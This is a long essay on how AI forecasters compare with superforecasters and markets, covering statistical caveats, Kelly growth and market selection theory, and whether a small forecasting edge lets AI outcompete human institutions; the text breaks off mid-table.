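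This result need not contradict FutureEval, where the Pros were still slightly ahead over roughly the same months, because the bots faced different human opponents. FutureEval used a team of selected professionals, while the people who enter the Cup compete as individuals and are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

The Cup also rewards forecasters who stay close to the right answer longest. A bot can check the news every day on every question, which most people cannot do. FutureEval counts only the forecast that stands when a question closes, so frequent updating helps less there.

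Luck also strongly affects who wins a Cup, because there are only about fifty questions and the winner is the best of hundreds of entrants. On the Spring leaderboard that ranked Pros and bots together, first and tenth place were about five points apart, but each entrant's score over 99 questions had a margin of error of six points or more. With half as many questions, the margins would be about 40% wider. If people and bots were equally good, each would win some Cups.

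de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares the Cup results to exhibition matches, although he works with an AI forecasting company and thinks that AI is now close to human performance. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He finished ahead of four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them. His success may partly reflect luck, but it also suggests that general-purpose models now supply much of the skill.

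### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Unlike the two Metaculus tournaments, ForecastBench uses superforecasters certified by the company Good Judgment. It contains two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about data series such as share prices and economic statistics, while market questions come from prediction platforms and are often about one-off events.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, but those questions favour a forecaster who can look up a lot of data quickly.

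Statistical tests found no significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and several AI systems, but this does not show that they are equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The Forecasting Research Institute says that the results fit parity better than superiority. It also cautions that the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison with current systems relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

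The extrapolation is necessary because the two sides answered different questions. For market questions, the benchmark adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's Brier score on each question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis that has not been formally reviewed, recalculates these scores. On 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the market averaged 0.1003, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on other questions.

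Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is therefore about 0.005 in Brier score, half the edge in the earlier example of a 70% forecast against a 60% forecast. Each side's score is uncertain by several times that amount.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that comparing AI with people who made their forecasts in July 2024 cannot show which is better now. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions are as demanding as they sound. For example, a forecaster can use climate data to estimate whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record.

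Hatch writes in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that current models and superforecasters have not answered any of the same ForecastBench questions. He calls for a contest in which both have the same questions, starting time, access to information and scoring rules, and says that no leading AI company has accepted his company's invitation to one.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in how AI compares with human forecasters, because it sells superforecasters' services and owns the trademark on the word "Superforecaster". It is also building its own AI forecasting tools, so evidence that AI forecasts poorly would not necessarily benefit it. Its objections still deserve an answer on their merits, and the institute had already conceded the most important one.

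FutureEval addresses some of the other objections. Its Pros forecast in 2026, answered the same questions as the bots, and could confer for three days. The bots and Pros still performed about equally, so the ForecastBench result is less likely to come only from an old human baseline. Hatch has already pointed out, correctly, that Metaculus's Pros are not superforecasters and do not follow the same team process, but nobody has shown that superforecasters would do much better than the Pros on these questions. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus as evidence that the Pros lead by a large margin. That was fair up to Q2 2025, but it isn't true of either season in 2026.

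Dominus tests whether the different mix of questions distorts the comparison. Forecasters generally beat a market more easily when its price is near 50%, so a set with many such questions could exaggerate their advantage. Correcting for the mix changes the superforecasters' advantage over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

#### Copying the market price

Good Judgment's most specific objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. On ForecastBench, forecasters see the price of a market question as it stood ten days before their forecast was due. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

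The price is certainly valuable. Dominus uses an index on which 50 corresponds to always saying 50%, and 100 to perfect forecasts.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models forecast barely better than someone who knew nothing when they weren't given the market price. Even when they were given it, their forecasts were less accurate than the price itself. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 scored significantly worse than the market.

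But the superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations. The prices therefore gave neither side an information advantage, though much of the skill on both sides came from them. Copying the price also can't explain why Cassi's system scored above the market, because the system would have scored only 72.3 even if it had found and copied the newer price on the day its forecast was due.

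It is harder to say whether Cassi's system beats the market or was lucky. When Dominus corrects for having tested 527 entries, none clearly beats the market. He treats Cassi as a special case, with a p-value of 0.004, because the Forecasting Research Institute had named the system before his analysis. This defence is weak because the institute named Cassi for having already come first on much the same data, so the choice was not independent of the result. The superforecasters' p-value of 0.017 does not have this problem, since they were the benchmark's human standard from the start.

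#### A test on interest rates

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI was about as accurate as the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, the superforecasters' probability of a cut was 100%, the market's was in the low 90s, and the AI's was below 90% for a time.

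One correct forecast is weak evidence. Going from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064 if the event happens. If the Federal Reserve had left rates unchanged, the superforecasters' logarithmic penalty would have been infinite. A longer record of such decisions would be better evidence, but they all depend on one institution and much the same economic news.

### Did both sides have the same information?

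In FutureEval, AI and human forecasters could both use public sources, but they did not necessarily read the same ones. de Neufville estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He works with the company Preseen. For one Cup question, its AI forecaster read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels. A person could have found these documents, but few would have spent the time.

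He thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but that its speed makes up for this. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, while an AI can work out historical frequencies for almost every part of a question. AI systems are also at some disadvantage in gathering information, because they can't read some web pages that people can.

Some developers pay for extra data. According to the Hindustan Times, the British company Mantic gives its AI specialised datasets from behind paywalls. But Liang's small budget suggests that expensive data are not essential. Developers can also run a bot repeatedly on past questions, with later news removed, to see which changes would have improved its forecasts. This practice counts as background knowledge, and human forecasters can't get it in the same way because they can't forget what happened.

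People and AI can therefore get equal scores in these tournaments without reasoning equally well from the same evidence. An AI could match a person by reading ten times as much, even if it judged what it read less well. Poor research might also hold back an AI that has better judgement. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the quality of an AI's forecasts is closely related to the quality of its searches, so research accounts for a good part of its performance.

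Researchers could separate the two by giving both sides the same documents and nothing else. The AI benchmark Prophet Arena does something similar by fixing the news sources its models may use. Hatch's proposed contest would not go as far, because with equal access to information, a faster reader can still read more of it.

### Combining an AI with the market

The AIA Forecaster, which the investment firm Bridgewater developed, shows how a system can be less accurate than a market and still provide information missing from the market's forecast. Several AI agents research a question separately, and each produces a probability. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements among the agents and searches for facts that could settle them.

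The last step corrects language models' tendency to make forecasts that are too close to 50%, such as 60% when the true chance is 85%. The system uses a fixed formula to push its forecasts toward 0% or 100%. For example, a formula that doubled the logarithm of the odds would change 60% to 69% and 80% to 94%. This can improve accuracy a good deal, although it adds no information or reasoning about the case.

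On ForecastBench, Alur and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between their system and superforecasters. They then tested the system on 1,610 harder questions from busy prediction markets, where it was slightly less accurate than the market price. Combining its forecasts with the market price was more accurate than using the price alone.

Averaging an AI's forecast with the market price can improve on the market even when the AI alone is less accurate, if the two make different errors. Suppose the evidence supports 70%, the market price is 62%, and the AI's forecast is 80%. Measured against 70%, the market's squared error is 0.0064 and the AI's is 0.01, but their average, 71%, has a squared error of only 0.0001. If the AI's forecast had been 60%, its own error would have been the same, but the average would have been 61%, with a squared error of 0.0081, which is worse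 than the market's.

The result is also evidence that the market's forecast was less accurate than the available information allowed, since another forecast based on that information improved it. The improvement may come from documents that the traders overlooked or from better reasoning about documents they had read.

Most of these tests used questions whose answers were already known when the system ran, so its searches could have returned news from after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues built a procedure to detect this. They also tested the system on open markets, where its forecasts were competitive with the market price, but they call that sample modest.

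### How much room is left?

Near parity with the best human forecasters is consistent with both positions on headroom, because AI systems had to reach that level whether or not they later surpass it.

Daniel Reeves argues that forecasts have little room to improve, partly from his 2010 study with Sharad Goel and others. In that study, prediction markets had only 3% less error than a simple statistical model for sports and 6% less for box-office revenue. If a market full of motivated traders can hardly improve on a simple model, most of the remaining error may be irreducible.

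Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that these percentages look small partly because of what they are compared with. The statistical model for American football used home advantage and each team's win-loss record. It improved on a model with home advantage alone by 0.8 points, and the market improved on the statistical model by another 0.4. The market thus added half as much as knowing how good the two teams were.

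For films, the simple model used the number of screens that would show a film and how often people searched for it online. This information was already enough to distinguish a blockbuster from an obscure independent film. The study measured errors on a logarithmic scale, on which a 6% improvement may represent a lot of money.

Alexander also argues that sport is a poor guide to politics because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Goel, Reeves and their colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing one. In those games, the markets' errors were 13.0 and 13.2 points, compared with 13.5 for the statistical model, so the markets' advantage was still only about 2 to 4%.

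The comparison with geopolitical questions is Alexander's best evidence. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. The markets score about 0.21 on sport, which is 0.04 better, while the Pros score about 0.12 on Metaculus's questions, which is 0.13 better. Political outcomes are evidently more predictable from the available evidence than sporting ones.

The same figures show that no forecaster, AI or human, can beat the Pros by more than 0.12 on these questions, and an unknown part of that 0.12 is error that no forecaster could eliminate.

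Differences among people suggest that ordinary forecasters, at least, were well short of the best possible accuracy. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as well as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. This fivefold longer horizon is a large gain compared with the day or so that AI has added to weather forecasts, but it does not show whether another gain of this size is possible.

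#### Three estimates of the limit

Alexander tries to put a number on the headroom. He uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, always saying 50% scores −20, the Pros score 35, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. He places Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, at 40 to 50. He then estimates the limit for AI from three analogies, which he calls anchors:

- If AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on the simple models in Reeves's study, it reaches 56.
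- If it improves on Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety improved on earlier superforecasters, it reaches 65.
- If the best forecasters are as far from perfection as the best chess players, it reaches about 85.

To show what these scores mean, Alexander imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. AIs at the three limits would give the event a 54%, 56% and 62% chance on average, respectively.

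The estimates rest on several rough conversions. Alexander describes some of his reference points as guesses and says that the calculations relied increasingly on AI.

The estimate of 65 depends most on Samotsvety's score. It adds the 15-point gap between the Pros' 35 and Samotsvety's 50 to the latter's 50. But that 50 is based on the team's own account of its record, and one of Alexander's reviewers suggested 40 for ordinary conditions. Using 40 reduces the gap to 5 points and the estimate to 45.

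The chess estimate uses the same gap. Alexander estimates that the best human players are about three pawns short of perfect play, and rounds this to three times the difference between Samotsvety and the Pros. With a gap of 15, that is 45 points, which gives 80 when added to the Pros' score and 95 when added to Samotsvety's. With a gap of 5, the estimate is 50 to 55. These estimates may be too low, because Leela's results without a knight suggest that three pawns may be too few, at least in fast games.

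In the estimate of 56, Alexander probably mistook the units in Reeves's study. He converts the study's errors into Brier scores and describes the differences of 0.8 and 0.4 as percentage points. But 0.4 is 3% of an error of about 13, and an error of 13 percentage points would mean a Brier score of about 0.02, far too good for predictions about evenly matched teams. The errors are probably in scoreboard points, from predictions of the winning margin, and do not translate directly into the accuracy of probabilities. If the resulting gain of about six points is added to Samotsvety's score, this estimate also falls by ten when that score moves from 50 to 40.

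One doubtful rating can therefore lower all three estimates to between 45 and 55. The estimates make moderate headroom plausible but do not measure it.

#### What 54% would mean

The gain from 50% to 54% is also easy to misread. Suppose that both the market and the AI are well calibrated, and consider only questions with a market price of 50%. The AI's forecasts q then average 50%, with some variance V. On the questions where the event happens, its average forecast is

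2 · E[q²] = 0.5 + 2V,

where E stands for the average over all these questions. Its expected Brier score is 0.25 − V. An average of 54% therefore implies a variance of 0.02, and the AI's forecasts typically lie 14 percentage points from the market price.

| Alexander's score | Average forecast when the event happens | Typical distance from 50% | Improvement in Brier score | Lead in FutureEval points |
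|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 54% | 14 percentage points | 0.02 | 4 |
| 65 | 56% | 17 percentage points | 0.03 | 6 |
| 85 | 62% | 24 percentage points | 0.06 | 13 |

An AI that gives a probability of 64% on half of these questions and 36% on the other half fits the first row. If it had to choose yes or no, it would be right 64% of the time, while someone who knew only the market price would be right half the time. So even Alexander's lowest estimate would be a considerable advantage on questions where the market is most uncertain.

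An AI's advantage would be smaller on most real questions. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for improvement.

Leads of this size should eventually be detectable in the tournaments. With a standard error of 3.2 points per season, a 13-point lead would be statistically significant in a single season, while a 4-point lead would take about two and a half times as many questions as one season provides. Detection would take longer in practice because many tournament questions are easier than those in the table. If the bots are still level with the Pros after several more seasons, Alexander's higher estimates will look unlikely for short-term questions of this kind.

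The room for improvement could be larger or smaller on other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that researchers found AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A conditional question might ask how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. The researchers expect gradual improvement. Forecasts that reach decades ahead are hard to test because checking them means waiting decades.

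The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to avoid some of these difficulties with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can save a game, continue it many times from the same point, and count how often each outcome occurs. This lets them estimate the true probability of an event, which they can't do in a tournament about real events, and so measure how far a forecaster is from the best possible accuracy. They can also change one decision and see what difference it makes.

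## Whether a small edge compounds into dominance

In the repeated contests described so far, the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the winner can reinvest the gains, the lead compounds. If two rivals start with the same amount of money and one's grows 1% faster per round, that one will have 2.7 times as much as the other after 100 rounds and about 21,000 times as much after 1,000.

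### How fast a better forecaster's money grows

Suppose a contract costs m dollars and pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A bettor knows that the evidence supports a probability p, which is higher than m. If the bettor stakes a fraction f of their wealth, the bet multiplies that wealth by 1 + f(1 − m)/m if the event happens and by 1 − f if it doesn't.

Over many bets these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. The average growth per bet, in logarithms, is

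g(f) = p ln(1 + f(1 − m)/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Growth is fastest when f = (p − m)/(1 − m). With this stake the two factors become p/m and (1 − p)/(1 − m), and the growth rate is

g = p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)) = D(p‖m).

This is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the market's, the same quantity that caps an AI's edge under the logarithmic score. Kelly (1956) derived the result in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* for a gambler who receives messages about the outcome before betting. At fair odds, the gambler's capital can grow no faster than the rate at which the messages supply information. For example, a gambler who learns the result of each fair coin toss in advance receives one bit per toss and can double their money every time.

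If a bettor believes the probabilities are q when they are really p, and stakes accordingly, their wealth grows at the rate D(p‖m) − D(p‖q), where m is the probabilities implied by the price. That rate is positive whenever q is closer to p than m is.

In the example of a 70% forecast against a 60% forecast, suppose the market price equals the human's forecast, 0.60. The AI stakes 25% of its wealth on each event. Its wealth grows by about 17% if the event happens and falls by 25% if it doesn't, which gives a growth rate of 0.0216 per bet. After 100 bets, the AI typically has about 8.7 times (e^2.16) its starting wealth. The human sees no reason to bet at this price and still has the original amount, even though the two forecasts differ by only 0.01 in expected Brier score.

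The result varies enormously with luck.

| Events that happen, out of 100 | AI's final wealth per $1 | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | $0.25 | 5% for this or worse |
| 65 | $0.95 | 16% for this or worse |
| 70 | $8.70 | The typical case |
| 75 | $79 | 16% for this or better |
| 78 | $297 | 5% for this or better |

The average over all possible results is about $59, far more than the typical $8.70, because a few very lucky runs pull it up. Someone who hears mainly about the luckiest bettors will therefore overestimate how much such an edge is worth.

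The size of the stake matters as much as the forecast.

| Share of wealth staked | Typical result after 100 bets, per $1 | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | $4.90 | 95% |
| 25% | $8.70 | 84% |
| 50% | $0.52 | 46% |

An AI that stakes half its wealth on each bet typically loses about half its money over 100 bets, even though its probabilities are exactly right. Growth also falls quickly as the edge shrinks. If the evidence supports 65% instead of 70%, against a price of 60%, the edge halves and the growth rate falls to about a quarter. Even with the stake that maximizes growth, the AI's wealth then typically reaches only 1.7 times its starting value after 100 bets.

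### When the most accurate trader ends up with everything

So far the price has stayed at 0.60 no matter how much the AI won. In a closed market, its winnings come from other traders, who then have less money to influence the price. Economists have long argued that the most accurate traders come to dominate the market through this process, an idea called the market selection hypothesis.

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes a simple market with two possible outcomes in each period. Every trader saves the same share of their wealth and divides the savings between the two outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign. The price of each outcome is then the average of the traders' probabilities for it, weighted by wealth. When an outcome occurs, the ratio between two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Bayes' rule, the standard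 formula for updating beliefs, changes the odds between two hypotheses in the same way.

Suppose an AI that estimates a 70% chance enters such a market with 1% of the wealth, and humans who estimate 60% own the rest. If the true chance is 70%, the AI typically owns half the wealth after about 213 periods, and the price has risen from 0.601 to 0.65. After about 425 periods it owns 99%. By then its wealth has almost stopped growing, because the price is close to 0.70 and the humans have little wealth left for it to win.

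Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that among traders who are equally patient and choose for themselves how much to save, those who make accurate predictions prosper most and drive the others out. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a wide class of economies with complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible outcome.

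For a series of independent events with fixed odds, they give each trader a survival index:

ln β − D(p‖q).

β measures patience, meaning the weight the trader gives to the next period compared with the present one, and D(p‖q) measures the error in the trader's beliefs. A trader with a lower index than someone else eventually has almost nothing. Willingness to take risks doesn't appear in the index. Someone who dislikes risk may win more slowly, but the long-run outcome is the same.

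The winner only has to be more accurate than its rivals. The economist Armen Alchian wrote in 1950 that the relatively fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. If the true chance is 70% and an AI's only rivals estimate 60%, the AI ends up with everything even if it estimates 61%, although this takes more than five times as long as it would with an estimate of 70%.

### Where the theorem fails

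Equal patience is a demanding condition. In the simple market above, a trader with patience β spends a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each period. Suppose the AI's owners spend 4% and the humans spend 1%. The AI's index is ln 0.96, or −0.041, and the humans' is ln 0.99 − 0.0216, or −0.032. The humans' index is higher, so they eventually own almost everything, even though only the AI forecasts perfectly.

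Markets are also far from complete. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives an example with a single investment whose value doubles each period. One trader correctly expects it to double, while an equally patient optimist expects it to triple and so saves more. They start with equal wealth, but after ten periods the accurate trader has less than 2% of their combined wealth. The accurate trader can't profit from the optimist's mistake because the market offers no way to bet against it. With enough additional contracts, the optimist's share of wealth would shrink toward zero instead.

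An AI could face the same obstacle. It might see that a company's managers have misjudged their customers, or that a government has misjudged a rival, but find no contract that pays out if they are wrong.

The theorem also assumes that the total amount of goods in the economy stays within fixed bounds. Kogan, Ross and colleagues show that the result also holds if traders' aversion to risk is bounded in a particular sense, but can't be extended much further. In a growing economy, traders with different preferences for spreading consumption over time may save at different rates, and this can outweigh a difference in accuracy.

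Even where the theorem holds, it describes only the long run. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) models investors who disagree about how fast the economy will grow, and finds that selection is "excessively slow" with realistic numbers. Slight differences in preferences are enough for an investor with badly mistaken beliefs to dominate. The 213 periods in the example above may take a few months for someone who bets daily, but they would take more than two centuries for a forecaster who can test only one prediction a year.

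*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) argues that competition between firms is even harder to predict. It describes a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise expected profits for their owners pay out so much in dividends that a run of losses eventually bankrupts them. In Blume and Easley's own model, each firm's profitability depends on prices, and prices depend on which firms have capital, so inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

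### What stops the compounding

A trader's own purchases push the price toward the trader's estimate. If the AI's buying in the 70/60 example raised the price from 0.60 to 0.65, its growth rate would fall from 0.0216 to 0.0056, and its money would typically grow 1.8 times over 100 bets instead of 8.7 times. The effect gets worse as the AI's wealth grows, because the best stake is a fixed share of that wealth. An AI with $1,000 needs to buy $250 worth of contracts, while an AI with $10 million needs to buy $2.5 million worth at the same price. Once it can't find enough sellers, its profit per bet stops rising and its wealth grows linearly again instead of compounding.

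A second AI that also knows the chance is 70% is an even more serious obstacle. The two compete for the same contracts until the price reaches 0.70, where neither has an edge. If they make different mistakes of equal size, neither can eliminate the other. In Blume and Easley's model, their shares of the wealth then keep swinging indefinitely, and each is almost broke at times.

Spending has a similar effect. An AI whose wealth grows by 0.0216 per bet gets no richer in the typical case if its owners withdraw about 2.1% after each bet, whether for profits, salaries or electricity.

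Trading also reveals what the trader knows, because anyone can adopt the new price as a forecast. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* extends the selection models to traders who base their beliefs partly on the market's consensus. In the original models, the most accurate trader takes over, and the market loses whatever it gained from opposite errors cancelling out. Traders who learn from the consensus can preserve that gain under some conditions. People who partly defer to the market may therefore last much longer than people who ignore it.

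If prices reflected everything that informed traders knew, nobody would have a reason to pay for information or analysis, and prices then couldn't reflect it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described this paradox in 1980. They argued that prices must stay wrong by enough to repay the people who correct them. Blume and Easley report a later study of such a market, in which traders who don't buy information survive alongside those who do because they avoid its cost.

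The paradox implies that the limit on what an AI can earn by reasoning better from public evidence changes with the cost of analysis. While careful analysis is expensive, prices can contain errors that only an analyst with unusually low costs can profitably correct, and the first such analyst may do very well. As cheap analysis spreads, the remaining errors shrink until the profit from correcting them covers only the new, lower cost of analysis.

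Governments and exchanges could also limit compounding on purpose. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes circumstances in which borrowing limits or transaction costs are desirable because people hold different beliefs.

### An AI analyst for mutual funds

One study suggests how much money such errors might once have been worth. Ed deHaan, Suzie Noh and Chanseok Lee of Stanford University and Miao Liu of Boston College tested whether an AI could improve the portfolios of American mutual funds using only public information. Walsh (2025) describes the experiment for Stanford's business school in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*.

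The AI was a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. It learned how 170 variables, such as company size, credit ratings and the tone of earnings calls, related to later stock returns. The researchers retrained it every year on the data available by then and applied it to 3,337 funds between 1990 and 2020, according to CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025).

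Each quarter, the AI ranked stocks by expected performance and replaced weak holdings with similar stocks that it expected to do better. It had to preserve features such as the fund's risk level and number of stocks. It changed about half of the holdings in a typical quarter.

The human managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million per quarter. The AI's changes added $17.1 million to that, and the AI outperformed 93% of the managers. The researchers doubted the result and spent a year looking for mistakes without finding any. The AI relied mostly on simple variables, such as company size and trading volume, but combined them in complex ways.

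deHaan's explanation is close to Grossman and Stiglitz's. Information can be free to obtain but expensive to use, and before AI a fund would have needed many more analysts to do the same work. On this view, the $17.1 million measures what it would have cost managers to extract more from public data, and their failure to do so wasn't necessarily poor judgement.

The study doesn't show that such gains compound. After each quarter, the researchers reset every portfolio to what the human manager had actually held, so the AI never reinvested its gains or had to trade a larger portfolio the next quarter. The study also used past prices, which the AI's hypothetical trades couldn't affect. A real fund that replaced half its holdings every quarter would have moved some prices against itself.

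Hindsight is also a problem in tests on old data. Annual retraining prevents the model from learning directly from the future, but the researchers chose the method and variables decades after much of the test period. Walsh compares the experiment to sending an AI analyst back in time to join a single team. Economists have found that patterns in stock returns tend to weaken outside the data used to discover them.

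Noh expects much of the advantage to disappear if every investor uses the tool. Arithmetic supports this, because investors as a group own the whole market and can't all beat its average return. Even a modest number of imitators would try to sell the same weak stocks and buy the same strong ones.

Studies of language models that read financial news report smaller gains. *The Inefficient Pricing of News* summarises this research, including Lopez-Lira and Tang's *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023). Stock prices take up to a few days to respond fully to news, which is long enough for sophisticated investors to make a small but statistically significant profit after trading costs.

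### Profits on prediction markets

In 2026, a developer at Preseen told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet real money. Hindustan Times gives the amount as $1.94 million and ranks it as the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

His money grew about 55,000-fold, doubling roughly every two weeks. A second run at that pace would have brought him more than $100 billion, but when Alexander asked whether he could repeat it, he said no. By his account, the exponential growth ended within months because his AI had already taken the money that could be won easily from other bettors on Kalshi, and because other people with similar AIs had begun to compete with him.

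This could happen without extraordinary forecasts. Alexander says that a bettor can often put only a few thousand dollars into a mispriced market before the price corrects. Suppose the limit is $3,000 and every bet offers the edge in the 70/60 example. Starting from $35, the bettor typically needs about 270 bets to reach $12,000, when the best stake reaches the limit. After that, each bet earns $500 on average, so reaching $1.94 million takes about 3,900 more. An AI that bets on hundreds of markets a week could place that many bets in seven months, but most people couldn't.

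The profit could also be pure luck. At fair prices, a bettor with no edge has at most a one in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million. If 100,000 people tried by staking everything on every bet, one or two would probably succeed and appear near the top of Kalshi's rankings, and we would not hear about the people who lost their $35. Kalshi's ranking supports the size of the profit, but only the individual trades could show whether it came from luck or skill. A lucky gambler would have made a short series of enormous bets, while a skilled bettor would have made thousands of modest ones.

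The developer's success also doesn't closely match his company's results in forecasting contests. Preseen missed the top five in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, and one of its bots had fallen to 40th place during the summer.

Traders can profit without forecasting better than others. Dan Schwarz, chief executive of the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that most of the AIs making money on Polymarket, another prediction market, aren't predicting better than anyone else. Some earn the difference between buying and selling prices, some exploit inconsistent prices, and others react to news before the rest of the market, an advantage in speed that lasts only until slower traders have read the same news. Schwarz sells forecasts, so he has no obvious reason to play down their value to traders.

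FutureSearch's own record is easier to check because the company publishes its trades. Once a week, it looks for large, mostly geopolitical markets where its forecast differs most from the price. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's Kalshi portfolio, which began at $100,000, gained 6% between June and September 2026. Schwarz says the company has made hundreds of trades but that its profitability "fluctuates wildly" because the sample is small.

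A calculation supports his view. FutureSearch gained about $6,000. If it had placed 200 independent bets of $1,000 each on contracts priced at 0.60, with no edge, luck alone would typically have moved the portfolio up or down by about $11,500.

FutureSearch also published a ranking of stocks in August 2025, and Schwarz says the resulting portfolio looked extremely good ten months later. Unlike the mutual fund study, the ranking was made in advance, so hindsight can't have shaped it. But it is only one portfolio over less than a year, and Schwarz points out that it shows only how well an older version of the system could forecast.

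## What this implies for AI and human institutions

The claim that advanced AI would outcompete human institutions is about contests such as markets, elections and wars, in which the AI faces organisations rather than lone individuals. It has four premises:

- the AI has a large edge in each decision;
- the contest has many rounds, and they don't all depend on the same luck;
- whoever wins a round can use the gains to win later ones;
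- the institutions have no comparable tools.

A strong premise can partly make up for a weak one. An AI with a small edge can still win if there are enough rounds, and one with a huge edge hardly needs its gains to compound. But if institutions use equally good AI, an AI competing with them has little edge to use repeatedly and few gains to reinvest.

AI has a large edge over people in chess, but in forecasting the best systems so far score only about as well as the best people. A firm that sets thousands of prices a day has many chances to use an edge, while a government that signs one treaty in a decade has few. Gains compound only if the winner keeps them and still has opponents to win from. Katja Grace points out in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that AI systems will probably not receive wages at first. (X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of human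 extinction or a comparable disaster.) The proceeds of their work would go to their owners, so success in the market would make those people and firms richer, not the AI.

### A firm with AI staff and a firm run by AI

Barak and Edelman examine the premise about tools by comparing a firm that has a human chief executive and AI staff with a firm run entirely by AI. They accept that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and much else. But both firms have AI with these skills, so the all-AI firm can gain an advantage only from better long-term strategy.

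A human chief executive can ask an AI adviser to simulate the effects of a decision and explain why it would help. For example, the adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the executive can check that reasoning. An AI chief executive would be more valuable only if it found good strategies that nobody could explain this way. Barak and Edelman compare such a strategy to a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. The board would have to trust the AI blindly, and the strategy would work only if the firm stuck to it.

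They doubt that such strategies work outside games, because the world is too unpredictable for elaborate plans. If a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each has a 90% chance, the plan succeeds only 12% of the time. But an AI that planned better and raised the chance of each step to 95% would succeed 36% of the time, about three times as often.

Barak and Edelman also argue that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, yet undergraduates can learn it. An AI adviser could therefore pass on much of what it discovers, provided the executive has time to listen. Grace thinks the time this takes matters mainly in brief, fast tasks. People who can multiply in their heads do so more often than people who have to fetch a calculator, but the time spent fetching one is negligible when the decision is a large investment. Similarly,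 an online retailer would suffer badly if a person had to approve every price change, but a company choosing where to build a factory can spend a week discussing it with little harm.

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. They say only that their conclusions are more likely to be true than false, and don't claim to have ruled out such a strategy.

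#### What chief executives' test scores show

Barak and Edelman's main evidence about human leaders is that Swedish chief executives don't come from the top 0.1% of the army's test scores. They find it implausible that companies are simply choosing badly when companies pay chief executives so much.

The need for other qualities, such as charisma, could explain why the chief executives of large firms score about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and no higher. Suppose companies choose perfectly and appoint only the best leader in every thousand men. If r is the correlation between test scores and ability to lead, these leaders will on average score about 3.4r standard deviations above the mean. To match the chief executives' scores, r would be 0.25. The scores are therefore consistent with more intelligence always making a better leader, with no diminishing returns, but with other qualities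 mattering too.

The chief executives' own scores even point the other way.

| Employees | Average score | Average annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
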